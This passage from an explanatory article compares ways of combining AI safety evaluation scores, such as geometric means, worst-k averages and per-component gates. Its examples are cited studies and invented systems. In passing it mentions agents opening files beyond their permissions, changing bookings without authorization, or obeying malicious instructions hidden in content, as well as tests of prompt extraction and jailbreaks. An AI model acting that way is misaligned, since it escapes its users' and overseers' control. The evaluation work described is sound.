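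CVSS version 4.0, released in November 2023, dropped these equations. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the organization that owns the standard, describes grouping about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 sets, which experts ranked by comparing them. Like the car industry, the maintainers of CVSS replaced a formula with a lookup table based on judgment.

### Multipliers that can only raise a risk

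Another design lets multipliers raise a risk score but never lower it. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a system for governing AI agents, adds up points for risky features, such as access to sensitive data or the absence of human oversight, then multiplies the total when certain features occur together. Each multiplier must be at least 1, their product can't exceed 2, and the final score can't exceed 100.

One of Quadri's examples is an agent that runs code and accepts user input. Addition alone gives it 63 points, and a multiplier of 1.5 raises that to 94, moving it from the high category to the critical one. In a test with six invented agents, the multipliers changed the category of two.

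The rule stops a low factor from shrinking a large risk through multiplication, as happens to the catastrophic fault in the RPN. Evidence of good practice, such as an audit, can still offset risk by subtracting points in the additive part. The cap of 100 also hides differences among the highest scores. Two of the six agents both score 100, although one had 86 points before multiplication and the other already had 100. Quadri set the weights partly by expert judgment and does not claim that they are optimal.

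### The case for multiplying probability by severity

Expected harm is a product, so a risk score that multiplies can be exactly right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this reasoning to score AI agents:

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

A language model judge checks for rule violations, such as changing a booking without authorization. Each task with a violation gets the severity score of its worst violation: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

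The average severity covers only the tasks with a violation, so multiplying it by the share of such tasks gives exactly the average severity over all tasks. This is true whether or not probability and severity are independent, so this calculation doesn't need the correction that a product of pass rates needs when its components are correlated.

Multiplying a violation's frequency by its severity can still hide how dangerous an agent is. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks, and another commits a high-severity violation on 1%. Both have an expected severity of 0.01 and a safety score of 0.99, because the scale treats a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. If the high-severity violation is deleting a company's database, and that is a thousand times as bad as a minor slip, the second agent's expected harm is 250 times the first's.

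The paper also defines two components in which higher is safer: compliance, the share of tasks without a violation, and a harm score, 1 minus the average severity. In these terms the formula becomes:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

This is the complement rule again, which keeps the total high if any one input is high. That exposes a danger when the inputs are risks, but can hide one when they are safety components, because one good component is enough to keep the total high. The agent with rare but severe violations has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0, and its overall safety is 0.99.

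Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, and they argue that averaging would hide rare catastrophic harm. Averaging can indeed hide such harm. If the agent with rare but severe violations scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, including its safety score would raise the average from 0.80 to 0.85.

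A separate safety score can still hide a danger, because it is itself an average over tasks. The paper therefore also reports compliance, the harm score and the number of violations at each level of severity. Among the 15 models tested, the most recent ones committed far fewer violations in simulated customer service. The most common violations involved incorrect charges or refunds, and severe ones were rare.

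Rare violations are also easy to miss in a test of this size. In the customer service test, each agent attempted 26 tasks five times each, for a total of 130 attempts. If an agent had a 1% chance of a severe violation on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, there would be a 27% chance of seeing no severe violations in the whole test, even if the judge made no errors.

### Does low capability make up for poor safety?

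A model that readily agrees to design a weapon is less dangerous if it doesn't know how. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, build this idea into a public dashboard. It rates 18 models on the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Each model gets a safety score s from 0 to 100, based on 19 benchmarks. The dashboard can combine this with c, the model's score on a general capability index:

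score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Users set the weight w with a slider. At 0 the score depends only on safety, and at 1 only on low capability. At 0.5 it is the ordinary geometric mean of safety (s) and low capability (100 − c), so a model with a safety of 20 and a capability of 10 scores √(20 × 90) ≈ 42. A model with a safety of 60 and a capability of 70 gets the same score, √(60 × 30) ≈ 42. The first model has only a third of the second's safety score on the benchmarks, but its low capability makes up the whole difference.

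The formula doesn't measure expected harm, although a similar argument motivates it. If harm depends on a model's willingness to cause harm multiplied by its ability, a rough risk on the same scale is (100 − s) × c / 100. That gives 8 for the first model and 28 for the second. The two formulas differ even more for a perfectly safe and maximally capable model, which has an expected harm of 0 but, with equal weights, gets the worst possible dashboard score.

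The dashboard's formula therefore treats capability as a danger in itself. That is defensible for someone who doubts that safety tests find every dangerous behavior, or who expects attackers to remove a model's safeguards. The expected-harm formula is better for someone who trusts the tests and wants to estimate the damage a model is likely to do now.

Either formula can hide weak safeguards when a model's capability is low. If the developer of the first model raised its capability from 10 to 70 without changing its safeguards, its rough expected harm would rise from 8 to 56, and its dashboard score would fall from 42 to 24. A buyer who had taken the earlier score as a measure of those safeguards would have been misled.

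Low capability can also offset a weakness that appears in the dashboard's worst-case view. This view uses a model's worst result on each test item, across reworded prompts and simulated deployments, instead of its average. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both score 72 in the average view, but in the worst-case view Llama drops to 36 and Gemma to 50. If Gemma's capability were 40 and Llama's 15, Llama would still rank ahead at equal weights, because 36 × (100 − 15) is slightly more than 50 × (100 − 40).

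Emmerson and colleagues made capability adjustable so that users could see how much the ratings depend on it. In their survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood whether higher or lower scores were better, even though high scores are good on a dashboard called the Systemic Risk Index. The users were less sure how the capability weight affected the rankings, and only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent.

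## What can evaluators do to keep a weak dimension visible?

The simplest remedy is to publish every component next to the composite, give a confidence interval for each, and name the lowest one. System D's report would then list four components at 1.0 and one at 0.3 beside the geometric mean of 0.79. If the 0.3 comes from 100 prompts, its 95% interval is 0.21 to 0.40. Readers can then see that the component is below the acceptable level of 0.5 and that sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

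Publishing the component scores takes little extra work, because the evaluator has already measured them. However, this only makes the scores available. The ranking stays the same, and a buyer can still read the composite and ignore the rest.

A weak result is easier to miss in a long table. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, tested language models on 57 safety tasks and printed all of the roughly 1,400 results. The top model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 0.90 but scored only 0.25 on resisting attempts to extract its hidden instructions. An older version of GPT-4 came second with an average of 0.89 and scored 0.70 on that task. Raising Haiku's 0.25 to a perfect 1.0 would have added only about 0.01 to its average. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but any average of 57 tasks dilutes a single result this much. Li and colleagues also name the weak task in their text,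 which makes it easier to notice than the table does.

### How much detail is enough?

A published component can hide a weakness if it is an average. Reynolds (2026) illustrates this in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* with three invented sets of 100 test items, each scored before and after a change in test conditions. The average change is zero in all three sets. In the first, no item changes. In the second, 50 items improve by 0.2 and 50 get worse by 0.2. In the third, no item changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.8 both times.

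The second pattern also occurs in real data. Reynolds cites a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the overall score was under one percentage point, while the median item-level movement was almost seven points. The comparisons are not independent, because they share models and questions.

A safety component could therefore stay at 0.9 from one version to the next even though the model now fails on different prompts. Reynolds recommends that developers keep detailed results, including item-level scores, prompts and the exact model version, so that later users can check the claims they care about. If the material is too sensitive to publish, developers can give auditors controlled access.

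### Averaging only the worst results

An evaluator can shorten a long table by reporting the average of the worst k results. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* did this when it compared models that reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on safety, and the size of the gap depended on the summary:

| Summary of the ten safety sub-tasks | Gap |
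|---|---|
| Mean | −2.9 |
| Worst sub-task | −11.3 |
| Average of the worst three | −8.2 |
| Average of the worst five | −6.5 |
| Three critical sub-tasks chosen in advance | −6.1 |

The direction was the same every time, but the mean showed only about a quarter of the gap on the worst sub-task.

A worst-k average doesn't become more lenient as a benchmark grows. If one component scores x and the rest are perfect, the average of the worst k is (x + k − 1) / k, whether there are five components or fifty. However, k has to be small. System B ranks ahead of System D when k is 2, with an average of 0.70 to D's 0.65, but D moves ahead when k is 3, with an average of 0.77.

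Like the minimum rule, a worst-k average is biased toward items that scored badly by chance. Some of the benchmark's safety sub-tasks have only 34 to 37 prompts, which gives a standard error of about eight percentage points when half of the attacks succeed. To remove this bias, Reynolds suggests using half of the trials to pick the worst items and the other half to estimate how bad they are.

Choosing the critical sub-tasks in advance avoids the problem. In the red-teaming study, experts picked three per dimension before seeing any model's results. A summary based on these sub-tasks misses failures the experts did not expect, so it works best alongside a worst-k average.

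### Measuring the distance from a perfect score

*Libra-Leaderboard* uses a different formula to combine a model's average safety score x with its capability score y:

score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

The square root measures how far the model is from the ideal point, where both scores are 1. Li and colleagues chose this rule because it rewards balance. They rejected the arithmetic mean because it ignores balance, and the root mean square, √((x² + y²) / 2), because it allows a high score on one measure to outweigh a poor one on the other. The root mean square of 1 and 0 is 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.70 for two scores of 0.7. The distance rule gives 0.29 for the first pair and 0.70 for the second.

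The same idea extends to any number of components. With five components, System A scores 0.59, System B 0.70 and System D 0.69, so the distance rule puts B ahead of D, while the geometric mean does not. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total. If one of n components scores x and the others are perfect, the distance rule subtracts (1 − x) / √n from a perfect score of 1, while the arithmetic mean subtracts (1 − x) / n. With twenty components, one at 0.5 and the rest perfect, the distance rule gives 0.89 and the geometric mean gives 0.97.

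The rule also depends less on the choice of zero. Moving every component's zero point by the same amount scales all the shortfalls by the same factor, so the ranking does not change.

However, the distance rule doesn't reduce the total to 0 when one component is 0. A system with one component at 0 and four at 1.0 still scores 0.55. The rule's effect also depends on where an evaluator applies it. *Libra-Leaderboard* applies it after averaging the 57 safety tasks, so it doesn't make Haiku's 0.25 any more visible.

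### Multiplying the whole score by safety

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give safety a stronger role in HarnessAudit, a test of AI agents and the software that runs them. This software, called a harness, gives an agent its tools and permissions and passes messages between agents. The test examines the full record of each run, because an agent can return a correct answer after opening files that it had no right to see. The score for each of the 210 tasks is:

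score = compliance × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability)

Compliance measures how well the agent kept to its permissions. Stability measures how well it coped with disturbances such as tool errors and malicious instructions hidden in content it reads.

The compliance term that Liu and colleagues call a "multiplicative safety gate" works as a discount rather than a cutoff. Compliance of 50% halves the score, and only zero compliance reduces it to zero. An agent with 50% compliance and perfect results on everything else scores 0.50, while one with 90% compliance and 0.5 on everything else scores 0.45. If the minimum acceptable compliance is 80%, the formula ranks an agent that falls short of it above one that meets it.

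Low compliance still lowers the score much more than it would in a geometric mean. The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the score can't be higher than compliance, and a pass mark of 0.8 rejects every run with less than 80% compliance. An equally weighted geometric mean of the same four measures could reach 0.84 with compliance at 50%. Adding more measures of task performance inside the brackets wouldn't reduce the effect of compliance. But as with any raw product, a run can fail even when every measure is above the pass mark. A run with 0.9 on compliance and 0.85 on the rest scores 0.77.

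HarnessAudit loses some of this strength by averaging compliance over tool use, resource access and information flow. An agent that broke every rule on information flow but obeyed all the others would get a compliance score of 0.67. This matters because Liu and colleagues found most violations in resource access and in information passed between agents. Multiplying by the lowest of the three area scores would reduce that agent's score to 0.

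### Setting a gate before ranking

A hard gate rejects any system with a component below a set level. Lonkar would rank only the systems that pass such gates, and he writes his rule for eligibility as a product:

eligible = [S ≥ τ] × [U₁ ≤ η₁] × … × [Uₘ ≤ ηₘ]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, so a single failed requirement makes the result 0. S is the overall score and τ is its pass mark. U is the upper confidence bound on one type of error and η is its limit.

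Evaluators can set a minimum score, or gate, for each component and use the composite to rank only the systems that pass every gate. If they measure the components correctly and set each gate at the acceptable level, a system with an unacceptable component can't pass or outrank a sound one. This holds for any composite rule and any number of components.

The choice of rule also matters less in the second stage. If every remaining component is between 0.5 and 1, the exchange rate between two equally weighted components in a geometric mean is at most 2, compared with 9 for System A, which the gate rejects.

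Gates protect only the components that have them, so an evaluator must decide which components are critical. Lonkar sorts errors into five classes, from cosmetic to legally critical, according to how people will use the result. A wrong date may be a modest problem in a search index but a critical one if it determines a filing deadline. Similarly, an AI system that handles medical records needs a gate on privacy, but one that writes public information pages may not.

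The threshold for each gate also needs a reason. Lonkar leaves the choice to whoever is responsible for the work, and Reynolds adds that they should justify it by the consequences and costs of the available options. A gate at 0.5 passes a system that scores 0.51 but fails one that scores 0.49, just as it fails one that scores 0.01. Publishing the component scores alongside the verdict at least shows which systems nearly passed.

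Setting several thresholds can make this cutoff less abrupt. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has long required minimum scores in separate areas for each number of stars, so a car that protects its driver very well but does badly on pedestrian safety can't earn five stars. An AI evaluator could likewise require 0.5 on every critical component for limited use and 0.8 for general release. If the thresholds are the same for every component, the lowest score determines the result, as it does under the minimum rule, but the result is one of a few grades. The scheme is more useful when the thresholds differ between components. For example, general release might require 0.99 on refusing help with weapons but only 0.8 on answering harmless questions.

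### Systems close to the gate

Sampling error causes wrong verdicts when a system's true score is close to a gate. Suppose an evaluator tests a component on 100 prompts and passes any system that scores at least 0.5. A system whose true score is 0.45 will pass 18% of the time, and one whose true score is 0.55 will fail 13% of the time.

Using confidence bounds, as Lonkar does, makes wrong passes rare but fails many systems that are only slightly above the gate. A system must handle at least 59 of the 100 prompts safely to show with 95% confidence that its true value is above 0.5. The system at 0.45 now passes less than 1% of the time, but the one at 0.55 fails about 76% of the time. Systems well above the gate still usually pass. System B, for example, would pass all five gates about 96% of the time if the errors were independent.

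Reynolds allows a result to be unresolved, as well as a pass or a fail. In an invented example, a law firm will use an AI research tool only if fewer than 3% of the final memos contain a serious defect. The firm checks 200 memos for each type of request and each test condition. One defect gives an upper bound of 2.35% on the defect rate, which supports using the tool. Eighteen defects give a lower bound of 5.90%, which rules it out. Two defects give an upper bound of 3.11%, so the result is unresolved, even though the observed rate is only 1%. The firm can then check more memos, but it can't improve the result by pooling it with results from an easier test.

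Strict gates need large tests. If a system makes no errors on n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Lonkar calculates that an operator would need about 2,995 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A single error would raise the requirement to about 4,740 cases. The number is higher if the cases resemble one another, as jailbreak prompts built from the same template do.

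Lonkar also warns that several separate 95% bounds don't hold together with 95% confidence. To claim 95% confidence in all of them at once, an evaluator must make each bound stricter. Even without this correction, an unacceptable system has at most a 5% chance of passing, because it must get through the gate whose limit it breaks. But an evaluator who tests many unacceptable systems should expect a few to pass.

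A failed gate need not rule out all use of a system. Lonkar compares the cost of accepting an answer with the cost of having a person review it. Review is worthwhile if the chance q that the answer is correct satisfies:

q < 1 − r − c / L

Here r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the cost of an error. If an error costs $100, a review costs $5 and 2% of reviewed answers are still wrong, people should review any answer with less than a 93% chance of being correct. The operator has to know how good the reviewers are, and Lonkar's paper has no data on that.

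### Should there be a composite at all?

Some researchers would drop the total score for at least some purposes. Gringras argues against basing deployment decisions on such a score, and Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how models interpret instructions, Reynolds says the evidence doesn't justify a universal safety score or a ranking of vendors.

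Reynolds makes a fuller case in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, which sets three requirements for a total. First, equal differences must mean the same thing on every component. Putting a legal score and a mathematics score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make a gain of 0.05 equally large on both. Second, it must be acceptable for success on one component to make up for failure on another. Third, the total must support a claim about something beyond the cases in the test. A total can meet one requirement without meeting the others. For example, it might predict a particular outcome well without measuring any single ability.

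The paper's main principle is that two findings can each be well supported without supporting a conclusion that depends on both. In one of Reynolds' examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Multiplying these figures gives 0.89, which looks like the share of reliable memos. But if the tool also overlooks a controlling court decision on 20% of requests, and nobody checks for omissions, at most 80% of the memos are sound. The 0.89 doesn't estimate anything, because the two percentages describe different tasks and different errors. A product of safety components can mislead in the same way if a reader interprets it as a probability.

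A defender of composites can reply that people who have to choose a system will combine its scores anyway. Without a published formula, a buyer comparing ten systems on eight components will trade off privacy against jailbreak resistance by intuition, using weights that nobody can inspect and that may change between meetings. If the formula is published, other people can criticize it and recalculate the result with different weights.

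This reply is persuasive for choosing among acceptable systems but not for deciding which systems are acceptable, since a gate requires no trade-off between components. Reynolds' example supports this distinction. The law firm measures defects and lawyers' time separately and treats a citation that leads nowhere as disqualifying. It must still decide how much extra review time it will accept to avoid a defect, which amounts to setting a weight, even if the firm never writes it down. A composite therefore seems reasonable for choosing among acceptable systems if the evaluator publishes the weights and lets readers change them.

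### An audit of Systems A, B and D

Suppose the fifth component of each system is jailbreak resistance, and the acceptable level is 0.5 for every component. The audit starts by comparing the rules:

| Rule | System A | System B | System D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.86 | D, A, B |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.79 | D, B, A |
| Harmonic mean | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.68 | B, D, A |
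| Distance from ideal | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 | B, D, A |
| Average of worst two | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | B, D, A |
| Minimum rule | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | B, D, A |

The disagreement between the rules is a sign that at least one system has lopsided scores. Four of the six rules put B first, but two of those, the harmonic mean and the distance rule, would rank D above B if D's jailbreak resistance rose from just 0.3 to 0.35. At 0.45, which is still below the acceptable level, D would also win on the average of the worst two.

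The next step is to remove one component at a time and recalculate the geometric mean:

| Component removed | System A | System B | System D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| One of the first four | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The scores of A and D both rise sharply when jailbreak resistance is left out, which identifies it as their weak component. A also overtakes B, so their order depends on that one test. This check finds only components that are weak compared with the rest of the system, so a system with 0.3 on everything would show no change.

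The evaluator then varies the zero point, counting anything below the new zero as 0:

| Raw value that becomes 0 | System A | System B | System D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

D leads until the zero point reaches about 0.24. In the last row, the zero point is the acceptable level itself, as in Derringer and Suich's method for industrial quality control. The geometric mean then gives zero to any system with a component at or below that level and ranks the rest. But a component just above 0.5 becomes a number close to 0, where small measurement errors have a large effect on the score.

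Finally, the evaluator applies a separate gate of 0.5 to every component. A fails with 0.1 on jailbreak resistance, D fails with 0.3, and only B is left to rank. With 100 prompts per component, the 95% intervals for jailbreak resistance are 0.05 to 0.18 for A, 0.21 to 0.40 for D and 0.60 to 0.79 for B, so none of them includes 0.5.

With a gate of 0.25 instead, A would still fail, but D's interval would include the gate, so its result would be unresolved. If further testing confirmed D's score of 0.3, D would pass and rank first again under the geometric mean. The choice between B and D would then depend on whether the operator can accept a system that gives harmful answers to seven in ten jailbreak attempts.
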